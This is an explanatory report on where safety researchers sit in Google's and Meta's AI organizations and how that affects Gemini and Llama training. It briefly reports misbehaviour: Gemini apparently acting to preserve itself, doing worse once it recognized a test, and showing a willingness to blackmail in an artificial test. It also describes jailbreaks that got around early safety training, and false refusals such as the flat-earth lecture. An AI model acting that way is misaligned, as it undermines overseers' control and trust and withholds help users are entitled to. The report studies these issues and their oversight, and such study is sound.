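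This matters for preference training because the app team hears from users first. Suppose thousands of people give a thumbs-down when the chatbot refuses to discuss a common medicine. The app team can loosen a filter or rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. But it needs the lab to change the model's own tendency to refuse, because that requires turning the complaints into new comparisons between answers and training the model again. The lab also needs the app team, since a lab that trains a model for many products may not know which of the model's behaviors annoy or endanger the users of a particular product.

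### The breakup of Responsible Innovation

While the model and the app sat in different divisions, Google broke up Responsible Innovation, the team that reviewed both. Its reviewers had objected to Bard's launch. Jen Gennai, who founded the team in 2018, suddenly left her post as its director in January 2024, according to Wired's report *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. Google then moved about 90 percent of the staff to Trust and Safety, which handles its content rules, and left the other 10 percent where they were.

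The team's size is less certain than the split, because the percentages come from a Google spokesman and the headcount comes from anonymous employees. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* gives only that one headcount, about 30 people. If both sources are right, about three people stayed and 27 moved. The team carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, or about 17 per member, which is a heavy load if each review involved much testing.

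Google said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* points out that this left it unclear how the company would check projects against its AI Principles. The move is defensible because Trust and Safety was already involved in how products reach the public, and reviewers in a large operational team may find it easier to get their advice carried out than 30 people in a compliance office. Gennai had also once led user research in Trust and Safety.

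But the old team had a broader purpose. It drew on experts in ethics, human rights and racial justice, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. Such experts may ask whether a product should exist at all, while a content-policy team more often checks whether the product's output breaks a rule. The move could have given the reviewers more everyday influence while making it harder for them to object to a whole product.

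### The image generator

On February 1, 2024, within weeks of the breakup, Google added image generation to its chatbot, including images of people. Google's reviewers had worried about such images for years, and stereotyping was one reason the company had not released its image generator Imagen in 2022. The chatbot feature used a later version, Imagen 2, and Google had adjusted the feature to show a range of people.

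It failed in the opposite direction when users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. On February 22 Google stopped the app from drawing people. Raghavan, whose division included the app team, wrote in a company post the next day that the adjustment had not allowed for requests where a range of people was plainly wrong. He added that over time the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts (false refusal).

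Both faults came from measures meant to make the product safer or fairer. A general instruction to vary the people in a picture works well when a user asks for "a doctor" but badly when the user asks for a soldier from a particular army and year. To catch this, testers needed to try requests that call for variety and requests where variety would be a mistake. Google had long looked for stereotypes, and a team that tests mainly for a problem it already knows can easily miss new problems caused by its fix.

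The failure also showed how awkward the division between model and app had become, because inside Google, which organization was at fault determined who had to fix the feature. Raghavan stressed that the app was separate from Google's underlying models and said Google had made the adjustment when it built the feature for the app. Three days later, though, it was Hassabis who answered questions about the feature at a trade fair in Barcelona. He hoped to have it back within a few weeks, but Google did not let the app draw people again until the end of August.

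There is no evidence that the breakup of Responsible Innovation caused the failure. The feature appeared on February 1, so it must have been largely finished when Gennai left. The upheaval may have distracted reviewers in the final weeks, but this is a guess.

### Safety staff move closer to the models

In a memo at the end of February, Pichai called the chatbot's results unacceptable and promised structural changes, better launch procedures and more red teaming. The structural changes came in April, when he announced in *Building for our AI future* that all teams building models in Google Research would join Google DeepMind. The Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move with them, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

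Other responsibility teams had recently joined the central Trust and Safety team, where Google was investing more in testing AI. The company therefore added safety staff both alongside the people who trained the models and in the team that checked finished products. Pichai expected this to strengthen the flow of information between models, products and users. Google was also standardizing its launch requirements for AI features. This might have mattered more than any transfer of staff, because most teams had been free to skip the old ethics review, and a standard requirement is much harder to skip.

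The April move reversed an important part of the 2023 merger by putting responsible-AI researchers and model builders back under a common boss below Pichai, this time Hassabis. Google Research dropped responsible AI from its main areas and kept computing systems, the foundations of machine learning, and applied science. Working in the same lab as the model builders made it easier for a researcher who studies stereotypes to ask for new training questions or a change to the reward before a model was finished, but it did not guarantee that the researcher would have any influence.

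One drawback of being closer was that the Responsible AI teams now worked for the executive whose models they were supposed to examine. In the same message, Pichai told employees that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". He also praised the company's habit of open discussion and did not mention safety research in that passage. Still, someone with an ethical objection to a product might have wondered whether raising it would count as open discussion or as a disruptive issue.

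### The app team joins the lab

On October 17, 2024, Google moved Hsiao's team into Google DeepMind. Pichai (2024) wrote in *The AI opportunity* that the move would improve feedback between the teams, bring new models into the app faster, and "make our post-training work proceed more efficiently".

The last reason is the best public evidence about who had been training the chatbot. Moving the app team would have had little effect on post-training if either the lab or the app team had done all of it. The remark makes most sense if both had a part in the work, or if one regularly had to wait for the other. But a single line in a staff memo isn't enough to tell how they had divided the work, such as whether the app team had its own raters or trained its own reward model.

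The new reporting line made it simpler to settle disagreements over how readily the chatbot should refuse. Previously, these were between a team under Raghavan and a lab under Hassabis, and only Pichai outranked both men. After the move, Hassabis could decide. On the same day, Raghavan gave up his division to become Google's chief technologist, and Nick Fox took over its remaining products, including Search and advertising.

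Hassabis may have pushed for this authority himself. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) gives two accounts of his later career, and in one of them he demanded more control after the image generator's failure and got it. The account is secondhand, but it fits the order of events. Within eight months of the failure, his lab had gained the app, the Responsible AI teams and the remaining model builders from Google Research.

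### August 2026

On August 5, 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of the lab. He became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers. He reports directly to Pichai as a senior vice president instead of chief executive. Josh Woodward, who had succeeded Hsiao as head of the app in 2025, remained one of the lab's leaders.

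Much of this had already happened informally. Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while". Constantin cites a report by the news site Semafor that Hassabis had been handing Gemini and consumer AI to Kavukcuoglu for a year. Kavukcuoglu had moved to Mountain View, and The Straits Times reports that most of the leaders working on Gemini are now in one place. Dean left Google on the day of the announcement to start a company. Two other Gemini leaders had also left, so Kavukcuoglu was the only one of the model's co-leads still at Google.

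The lab was under heavy pressure at the time. In April, co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees at a meeting that the lab needed to move faster, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). Google had promised its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June and still had not released it in August. As in the code red of 2022, Google was trying to catch up with rivals, now including Anthropic, but this time the pressure fell on the research lab because it was now responsible for the product.

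### Where safety leadership reports now

Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned safety teams in the August messages or listed safety among Kavukcuoglu's duties. Before the change, the lab had reviewed its own work through a Responsibility and Safety Council. Google DeepMind's undated page *Responsibility & Safety* lists the council's chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility.

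Three weeks after the leadership change, Google told staff that it would move the lab's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Gennai's reviewers had also been in that division when Google launched Bard. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates the team's move to early September. Shopifreaks (2026) summarizes a report by Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, who saw the internal email announcing the transfer.

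Besides writing policy, the team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and less able to see what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in the lab, but managers turned them down. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* and DIGITIMES both report that employees also feared they would become worse at spotting dangers in new models, including cybersecurity threats. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams together would help them shape safety across all its models and products.

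Google could also have argued that the move made the testers more independent. People who test a model for dangerous abilities are arguably freer to report bad news if they don't work for the executive who has to ship it. A bank's auditors don't report to its traders for the same reason. But the argument depends on the new division's interests. Global affairs has to persuade governments that Google's AI needs no stricter rules, and a finding that a model could help a terrorist makes that job harder. The experience of 2023 is not encouraging either. Kent Walker, then president of global affairs, had pressed the executives on the review council to fast-track AI projects.

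The loss of access may be the more serious problem. If the staff are right that they will see less of the Gemini teams' work, they will have less chance to influence preference training and will depend more on whatever authority they have at launch.

The safety research groups that stayed in the lab are therefore under Kavukcuoglu, while the responsibility team is under global affairs, and Pichai is the only leader they share. The Responsible AI researchers who joined the lab in April 2024 may not have been part of the team that left, since DeepMind had its own responsibility staff. Still, the transfer conflicts with the reason Pichai gave in 2024, that such people should work close to where Google builds its models.

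| Date | Gemini models | Chatbot app | Safety and responsibility staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Hassabis | Hsiao, under Raghavan | Responsible AI under Manyika; main launch reviewers in global affairs |
| January 2024 | Hassabis | Hsiao, under Raghavan | Most launch reviewers move to Trust and Safety |
| April 2024 | Hassabis, with model builders from Google Research | Hsiao, under Raghavan | Responsible AI teams move to Google DeepMind |
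| October 2024 | Hassabis | Hsiao, under Hassabis | No transfer announced |
| August and September 2026 | Kavukcuoglu | Woodward, under Kavukcuoglu | Responsibility team moves to global affairs; research groups stay in the lab |

### Did the lab absorb the product team, or become one?

Judging by the organization chart, the lab absorbed the product team. Google moved Hsiao's staff into Hassabis's organization rather than moving the model builders into hers. Both men who have led the combined unit came from research. Kavukcuoglu founded DeepMind's deep learning team and led the work on WaveNet, which generates speech, and on DQN, which learned to play Atari games. The lab also still does science with no obvious connection to chatbots. After the August change, a Google spokesperson told Nolan that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy (*How stalled models, missed deadlines,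 and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026).

Google, however, expects the lab to work like a product group. In April 2024 Pichai said he was concentrating the model builders there because Google needed to deliver AI to "users, partners and customers", and he left much of the more basic computer science to Google Research. In his message of August 2026, Hassabis called the lab "the AI engine room of Google" and counted the app's more than 950 million monthly users among its successes, alongside its scientific work. In June Brin described Kavukcuoglu as the person who "organizes the groups and has them deliver stuff", according to The Straits Times. The lab also faced a crisis over a model that was two months late, which would not have happened if Google judged the lab by its findings.

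Employees' accounts also suggest that the lab's priorities had been based on product concerns. One engineer told Nolan that Google neglected coding in the summer of 2025 because it was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Three engineers described the loss of a separate chief executive as a step in the lab's absorption into the rest of Google, and one called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". They spoke anonymously at a time of low morale, and Google disputes that power was shifting away from London. But the trend they described fits what Google announced from 2023 on.

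*Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said leaving to work outside a public company would make room for decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. Dean was talking about his new company, not Gemini, but he evidently felt that limit at Google, even in a part of the company that had once been its most academic.

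The two views are compatible, because researchers run the chatbot's training and Google judges them largely by how well the product does. For safety researchers in the lab, this means the executive who can approve a change to Gemini's training is also responsible for the app's growth and the next model's release date.

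## What do safety researchers do in Gemini's training?

Safety researchers at Google help train Gemini as well as test it. They write questions meant to draw harmful answers from the model and example replies based on the company's content policies, and they collect comparisons for the reward model. A team called Gemini Safety does much of this work. Google DeepMind's better-known alignment researchers focused for years on far more capable systems that did not exist yet, and only recently turned to Gemini's everyday training. Google has published much more about its methods than about who makes the decision when safety and helpfulness conflict.

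### From prompts to a finished chatbot

*Gemini* (2023), a technical report that Google later revised, describes how the first Gemini models were trained. The steps are largely those OpenAI used for InstructGPT, but AI models supply some of the prompts and example answers. Google also gets prompts from outside vendors and licensed datasets. Experts write some of the answers, and a model drafts others, which a person sometimes revises. Developers call training on such examples supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.

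Google alternates between reward modeling and reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning exposes weaknesses in the reward model, staff collect new ratings to improve it, so a safety researcher who finds a fault in one round can supply data for the next. In a test of how well the chatbot handled images, raters compared a version trained with SFT alone with one that had also gone through RLHF. They favored the RLHF version by 0.22 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, where zero means no preference.

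Google also found that the value of raters' judgments depended greatly on which prompts it chose and how it produced the candidate answers. For example, if every candidate answer to a question about a medicine is a refusal, raters can't show that they would prefer an informative one. The people who prepare the comparisons may therefore influence Gemini as much as the raters do.

Google trained two variants of each model, a Gemini Apps model for its own chatbot and a Gemini API model for outside developers to build into other products. Chatbot users see only what Google decides to show them, while developers get safety filters with default settings and instructions for using the model responsibly. The separate chat variant helps explain why Pichai expected post-training to become more efficient when the app team joined the lab in 2024, but Google does not say which team trained which variant.

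### How content policies become training data

Google's safety policies for Gemini cover child sexual abuse material, hate speech, harassment, and dangerous content such as instructions for making weapons. Staff used these policies to list about 20 types of harm. One is "ungrounded medical advice", which seems narrower than LaMDA's earlier rule against medical claims because it allows well-founded advice.

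Staff then needed questions that would lead an unprotected model to cause each type of harm. Policy experts and engineers wrote some, based on failures they had already seen. They generated others by giving language models the text of a policy and a few keywords, such as the names of groups that hate speech targets. More came from automated red teaming, in which software searches for prompts that make the model break a policy.

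To get good answers to these questions, Google used people and a method loosely based on Constitutional AI, a technique from its rival Anthropic. Google's method works roughly like this. Suppose a user asks which party to vote for, and the model drafts an answer that favors one. Google gives a language model the draft and a passage, adapted from its content policy, against taking sides on elections. That language model rewrites the answer to fit the passage, or picks the best of several candidates. Google then trains Gemini to imitate the result. Google calls these passages "constitutions" and uses different ones for different types of harm.

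When a model applies a policy instead of human raters, the people who write the policy have a fairly direct influence on training. Raters each interpret the policy, and some misread it, whereas with a model the wording affects thousands of examples at once. Staff can also revise a passage and generate new answers much faster than they can retrain a large group of raters. But one careless sentence can make the chatbot too cautious or too permissive across a whole subject.

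Google's researchers had trouble keeping up with new kinds of harmful questions, because training Gemini on a handful of recent examples taught it to handle those but not similar ones. They got better results by having the model reason through the policy step by step, so that it learned the general idea as well as the examples. They also found that safety training on text did not carry over to questions that included pictures, so they had to build a separate dataset for those. For other languages, local experts chose the subjects, because the groups most exposed to hate speech differ between Japan and the United States, for example. LaMDA's safety objectives had been written for a US setting.

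The hardest problem was false refusal. The *Gemini* report acknowledges that an answer that only cites a policy and declines to help is harmless but useless. It illustrates Google's progress with a request for a credible-looking web page claiming that the Earth is flat. An earlier version of Bard wrote the page. The newer model called the project "ethically questionable", recommended scientific sources, and suggested clearly labeling any satirical page as satire. Google presents this answer as both safer and more helpful. It is safer, but a comedian or a teacher preparing a lesson on misinformation would have found Bard's answer more useful.

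### Safety's share of the reward

For reinforcement learning, Google collected comparisons that were specifically about safety and added them to the data for its general reward model. DeepMind had trained a separate model to detect rule-breaking for Sparrow, so that team could see how much each score counted. When a developer mixes the comparisons together, the balance depends partly on how many there are of each kind. If a share $\alpha$ of them concerns safety, and each comparison counts equally, the reward model's average loss is

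$$\text{loss} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{general}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{safety}}$$

Here $L_{\text{general}}$ and $L_{\text{safety}}$ are the average losses on the two kinds of comparison. With 5,000 safety comparisons out of 100,000, $\alpha$ is 0.05. Adding another 5,000 raises it to about 0.095. The increase makes little difference to a request for bomb-making instructions, because almost every rater will prefer a refusal. It matters more for a question like the one about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets, where a rater working on safety might prefer caution and one working on general quality might prefer a full answer.

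A safety team can supply excellent data and still have limited influence if someone else decides how much of it to use. Google has not published the proportions for Gemini's training data or named the people who set them.

### What Google found before release

Google's developers used one set of tests to find and correct faults in Gemini during training. A group outside the development team ran another set, called assurance evaluations, to inform the decision to release. This group gave the developers only general findings and withheld its test questions, because the developers could otherwise have trained Gemini on them, and it would have passed without becoming any safer. Sharing less detail also reduced the evaluators' influence over training.

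Gemini broke the content policies less often with each version, but Google's testers said medical advice and harassment needed more work. They also showed the models pictures of people and asked questions that usually can't be answered from a picture, such as how educated the person was. The models sometimes answered anyway. The testers did not find that the models consistently made more of these guesses about one group than another, though with video some guesses could have reinforced stereotypes. Simple jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, also got early versions to help with requests that promoted violence and self-harm. Google says it used this finding to protect later versions.

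On a standard test of stereotyped answers, the models' average score was close to zero, where zero means no overall bias. Google's researchers were right to be cautious about this result, because large models now get nearly every question right on most such tests. The tests can therefore no longer reveal much about subtler bias.

Google also tested more methodically than it had with Bard. It still let tens of thousands of employees try Gemini Advanced, the chatbot's most capable version, but also trained 164 testers from 24 countries, who contributed more than 1,400 questions and conversations. Independent groups examined a December 2023 version of the underlying model for several weeks. They designed their own tests and wrote their own reports, but could not inspect the model's internals and did most of their work with safety filters on.

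Google DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation team assessed the model's likely effects on society, and the lab's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the team's work. A separate Google team assessed the chatbot before launch. Google released the models after these reviews, so the reviewers evidently did not think any known weakness should stop the launch. Outsiders can't easily judge whether they were right, because Google gave no rates for the findings on medical advice and harassment, and "particular room for improvement" could mean one bad answer in 20 or one in 2,000.

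### More feedback from models

By the time of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google was relying more on AI models to produce and check the training signal. Staff used Gemini itself to help control the quality of the data for SFT, the reward model and reinforcement learning. Google also used more computing power for reinforcement learning. Some rewards came from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs correctly, and others from a model's assessment of the answer, so human raters did not have to judge every answer.

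Human preferences still mattered. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a short document about the model, lists human preference data among the materials for post-training. Google also measured its success partly by LMArena, a public website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 122 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the site's Elo scale, which comes from chess, the chance that a visitor prefers the stronger model is

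$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-122/400}} \approx 0.67$$

so the newer model would win about two votes in three. Such votes reward answers that people enjoy reading, and visitors to the site do not have Google's safety policies in front of them. A team that wants to climb this ranking has a strong reason to reduce false refusals and a weaker one to prevent rare but serious harm.

Google paid attention to both safety and helpfulness. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the new models were better at answering safely without lecturing users or interfering with legitimate uses. By this time, the automated red teaming looked for unhelpful answers as well as policy violations. This was a change from 2023, when Google presented a lecture about the shape of the Earth as an improvement. Gemini Safety does much of the automated red teaming, but little of its work appears in research papers because it mostly applies existing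 techniques.

Google's public accounts of new models have sometimes come late or contained little detail. In spring 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which describes a model's limits and test results. Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break promises Google had made to governments. Google said it had run its development tests and assurance evaluations before release. It later published a six-page card, but Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the card's information on safety tests "meager", according to Fortune. Google denied breaking its commitments and promised a fuller technical report, later published as *Gemini 2.5*.

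The cards for later models give more information in some respects. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind promised more detail than before on training data and intended uses. But the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers back to that document for the safety policies and the approach to testing. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which covers a smaller model, reports content safety "similar or improved" compared with its predecessor and says that red teaming beyond the strict policies found no "egregious concerns". It does not explain how safety researchers achieved these results.

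Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) had a similar complaint about training data. Google had told the center that it used "most of these industry methods" to acquire data. CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives that answer zero points because it does not identify the methods. By October 2026, Google DeepMind's index of model cards, *Model cards*, had grown to include Gemini 4 Argon.

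### Present models and future ones

In February 2024, the same week Google stopped its chatbot from generating images of people, news came out that Google DeepMind had a new organization called AI Safety and Alignment. Google DeepMind chose Anca Dragan to lead it. Dragan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had also worked on self-driving cars at Waymo, and she kept her university post. She told TechCrunch the organization would help models understand human preferences and values, recognize what they don't know, and resist attacks. Its immediate tasks included preventing bad medical advice, protecting children and avoiding the amplification of bias, according to Best of AI's *Google DeepMind forms a new org focused on AI safety* (2024), a summary of the same news.

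Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) explain in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that one team in the organization, Gemini Safety, handled "safety training for the current Gemini models". Another team looked for ways to train models that respect a variety of values and viewpoints. Their own team, AGI Safety and Alignment, had the rather different mission of working on existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The team had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in 2024 by the time they wrote, to between 30 and 50 people.

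Some of the AGI team's research was about preference training for systems whose answers no rater could judge unaided. One proposal is debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides and a less capable judge decides who is right. If it worked, a developer could use the verdicts as a training signal. Shah and colleagues report that in early results, when the debaters had information the judge lacked, debate worked much worse than giving the judge that information. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, weak judges did no better with a debate than without one. The arguments seemed good, so the team suspected that the models were poor judges and began training them to judge more like people do.

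In work with a more immediate use, the team studied people who check facts in AI-written answers, which is part of what Google's raters do. Showing them evidence that an AI had found helped a lot. When the team added the AI's reasoning and confidence, people tended to trust it too much and became less accurate. A company that gives its raters an AI assistant could therefore get worse preference data without noticing.

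The team also led the company's work on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's plan for models that become capable of causing severe harm. Researchers test each major model for dangerous abilities, and the plan describes the protections Google should consider if a model has them. In 2024 Shah and colleagues agreed with the criticism that the framework contained no firm commitments. They argued that the science was too new for such commitments and that it mattered more whether the tests took place. That is a reasonable defense of the testing, but without commitments the framework does not oblige Google to act on the results.

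### Why the alignment team moved closer to Gemini

The AGI team long avoided working on Gemini's current priorities. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that such projects took a lot of effort and seemed to offer poor lessons about future risks. This was reasonable while models were weak, because a method for stopping a chatbot from giving careless medical advice may reveal little about how to control a system that can outwit its developers.

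The team has since changed its mind. Its leaders now think that current models probably resemble the ones that will soon speed up AI research, so progress on today's models has a good chance of carrying over to them. They also want to be ready in case a near-future Gemini model starts to drive that research itself. In a new area of work called Deep Alignment, the team looks for methods likely to work on future systems and then "works closely with Gemini teams to land their projects in production".

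Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, concede that their focus on future systems probably made them slow to take up useful work on present ones. They expect to spend a growing share of their effort on putting research into practice. They describe their role as mainly producing evidence and better techniques, which they say they prefer to advocacy. Researchers with that attitude may find it easier to work with a product-minded training team, but they depend on that team being willing to follow the evidence.

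Part of the new work takes place outside training. In 2025 Google DeepMind began hiring for Applied Interpretability, a subteam that uses a model's internal activity to make the released product safer. Interpretability researchers helped develop probes, small classifiers that read this activity and can detect attempts at misuse. Other researchers worked with Google's security staff on systems that monitor AI agents inside the company. A probe can catch a dangerous request that training did not prepare Gemini to handle, but it does not change how Gemini would have answered.

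The researchers also investigate odd behavior. In one case, Gemini appeared to be acting to preserve itself, and they traced this to ambiguous instructions. In another, it behaved worse when it identified the exercise as a test, because it treated it as a test of strategy. Both findings help the people who train the model. For example, penalizing the apparent self-preservation would not have fixed the unclear instructions.

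### The influence of example answers

The most informative experiment on where safety researchers can make a difference came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team in 2026. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only learned to predict text and trained them on Gemini's usual example answers, without reinforcement learning. They then compared these models with the versions Google had released.

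The tests covered harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, moral dilemmas, and programming tasks on which a model could cheat. The researchers also used 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of Google's AI Studio and had other models judge the answers. To the researchers' surprise, the partly trained models behaved much like the released ones in all of these tests, including in how often they refused harmless requests. They concluded that example answers are a particularly good place to intervene, and planned to intervene there.

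If the researchers are right, the people who choose Gemini's examples have more influence over its safety than the people who design its rewards. Preferences can still matter, because models write some of the examples, and if those models went through preference training, their habits could pass to the new one. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning added little after SFT, but not what it would have done in place of SFT. The researchers limit their claim to Gemini and warn that it may not hold for future versions.

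Choosing better examples is also difficult. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, a companion article by the team at Google DeepMind, reports that removing every answer that shows an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. Even a safety team with full control over the examples might therefore be unable to remove a particular behavior. The researchers looked at three traits that Gemini picked up at this stage and other models did not: negative emotion, confusion about dates, and a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly artificial test. They considered seven possible explanations for the failure of filtering.

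### Who sets the training objectives?

Google's job advertisements are the clearest public evidence that safety staff do more than evaluate models. Google DeepMind's advertisement for a *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety* describes the team as "accountable for the safety and fairness behavior" of its latest models. New members carry out post-training, work on data and algorithms, and design evaluations. The team must make Gemini "maximally helpful" as well as safe, so the same people have to deal with both harmful answers and false refusals. Google uses the team's work in its chatbot, cloud service and Search.

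A more senior position involves still more control. Google's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026) describes a researcher who would "design and ship" training methods, including reinforcement learning, and take them from research to the finished model. They would also bring ideas from the AGI team into practical training. Google wants new methods because refusals and filters were designed for single exchanges and are not enough for agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

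The two advertisements describe what Google hopes new hires will do, and may exaggerate it, but they match the alignment team's own account. Together they show that safety researchers at Google can set training objectives for safety, supply the data and build the tests. The responsibility team that moved to global affairs in 2026 mainly does testing and policy work, while the teams that work on Gemini's behavior stayed in the lab.

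Gemini Safety runs only part of the process, however. Google describes it as a partner of "the Gemini post-training organization", which suggests that another group assembles the final training run. If adding safety data makes the chatbot less popular on LMArena, the two groups have to agree on how much to include, and Google has not explained what happens if they can't. Google prefers candidates for the senior position who can "influence stakeholders" and "resolve incentives". Such phrases are common at large companies, but they suggest that the head of a safety project at Google still has to persuade people who are judged on other goals.

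## How did Llama pass from Meta's research lab to a product group?

On Friday, February 24, 2023, Meta's research lab, FAIR, released LLaMA, the first of the Llama models. The following Monday, Mark Zuckerberg announced a "top-level product group" for generative AI. The group became GenAI, and by July it had released Llama 2, including a chat version that had gone through preference training. Some of LLaMA's creators had moved to GenAI, but they had no finished chatbot to bring. Much of the early experience with preference training came from other Meta researchers, who had built an assistant that the company never released.

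Zuckerberg put Ahmad Al-Dahle in charge of GenAI, reporting to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. Al-Dahle had joined Meta in 2020 after 16 years at Apple. Zuckerberg wanted chat features in WhatsApp and Messenger, new image filters and ad formats for Instagram, and eventually "AI personas" that could help people in various ways. Researchers on longer-term projects would stay outside the group, according to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products*.

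Barinka (2023) reported in *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg goes big in the chatbot wars* that GenAI started with dozens of employees from teams scattered across the company. Some of Meta's AI teams were scattered because, eight months earlier, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth had broken up the central AI division and made product groups responsible for their own AI systems. Zuckerberg still wanted research to reach products faster, but he now thought generative AI needed a single team under a product executive. He was also cutting costs and had laid off 13 percent of Meta's workforce a few months before.

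### What moved with Llama

The two Llama papers show how much changed in five months.

| | LLaMA, February 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation on the paper | Meta AI | GenAI, Meta |
| Authors | 14 | 68 |
| Training text | Up to 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of words) | 2 trillion tokens |
| Processor time for the largest model | About 1.0 million hours | About 1.7 million hours |
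| Chat version | None | Llama 2-Chat |
| Intended users | Researchers | Researchers and businesses |

In *LLaMA* (2023), Touvron, Lavril and colleagues set out to build models that took little compute to run and were trained only on public data. They trained the models to predict text and left instruction training mostly for later. Their safety work was mainly testing the models for bias and toxic language. GenAI therefore had to build a preference-training program when it took over Llama, rather than take an existing one from FAIR's safety researchers.

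Six of LLaMA's 14 authors also worked on *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), including Hugo Touvron, the first author on both papers. *Llama 2* thanks four others from LLaMA for helping to start the work. A larger share of Galactica's authors, eight of nine, worked on Llama 2. Galactica was a language model for scientific writing that Meta had released in November 2022. The other 54 of Llama 2's 68 authors had worked on neither model. Of the 13 people listed as project leaders, three came from LLaMA and three from Galactica.

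GenAI also still relied on research equipment. Touvron and colleagues trained Llama 2 partly on Meta's Research Super Cluster and partly on the company's production computers, and they published the code through the research account used for LLaMA. In practice, the product group took over a research project and added many more people.

FAIR's original LLaMA team soon broke up, so its link to GenAI did not last long. Six of LLaMA's authors had lost or left their jobs by mid-2023, according to *Where Is Meta’s Generative Play?*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Two of the authors, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, founded the French AI company Mistral. Maginative's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus* reports later departures to Mistral and other rivals. By then, at least four of the six people who worked on both Llama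 papers had left.

### Who decided to invest in preference training?

Before ChatGPT, Meta's leaders did not treat language models as a priority. Ross Taylor, who led the research on Galactica, recalls having a team of seven or eight people when OpenAI had perhaps 200. In Lambert's *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, he says that his team put a demo online early to learn quickly how people would use the model.

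The demonstration drew heavy criticism for producing convincing falsehoods, and Meta took it down. Taylor's team had tried to prevent offensive output by blocking certain words, but the filter caused a second backlash because it also blocked harmless uses of those words, much like a false refusal. Taylor doubts that RLHF would have saved Galactica, since many people still distrusted Meta after the 2016 US election. He is defending his own project, but his point is reasonable, because a small startup could release a faulty chatbot without reviving an argument about the company's effect on democracy.

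ChatGPT appeared about two weeks after Galactica. Thomas Scialom, a Galactica author who later led post-training for Llama 2 and Llama 3, told the podcast Latent Space that Meta's leaders then wanted the researchers to "make a ChatGPT as soon as possible". By his account, the company spent a month or two working out what to do. Scialom was already working on Galactica Instruct, an assistant for scientists who write papers in Overleaf, an online editor. A user could ask it to swap two columns in a table or find a source for a claim. Galactica Instruct was the first project at Meta to collect human ratings for RLHF, but the company never released it because of the reaction to Galactica.

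Preference training at Meta therefore seems to have begun among researchers, before Zuckerberg announced GenAI. Executives then made the work urgent and funded it. As a doctoral student, Scialom had used a model instead of human judges because academic researchers could not afford continual annotation. At Meta he could hire raters, but he still did not know how many ratings he needed to train a good chatbot. His team considered figures from 100,000 to 10 million. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published enough detail to answer this, and small academic experiments could not show what would work at that scale.

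After FAIR's Paris office produced LLaMA, Scialom worked mainly with Lample on turning it into a chat model. He says the project had full support from Meta's leadership and was one of the company's main priorities, but he does not say whether Zuckerberg, Cox or someone lower down approved the spending. In Scialom's account, Meta took up preference training to compete with ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI's work on InstructGPT had come partly from an alignment team.

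A competitive motive affects who has influence at the start. At Meta, language-model researchers were the first to build this kind of training, and their immediate task was to make a useful assistant. Any safety specialists had to find a place in their project. The motive does not make the training unsafe, because the same ratings can teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests.

### FAIR after GenAI took over

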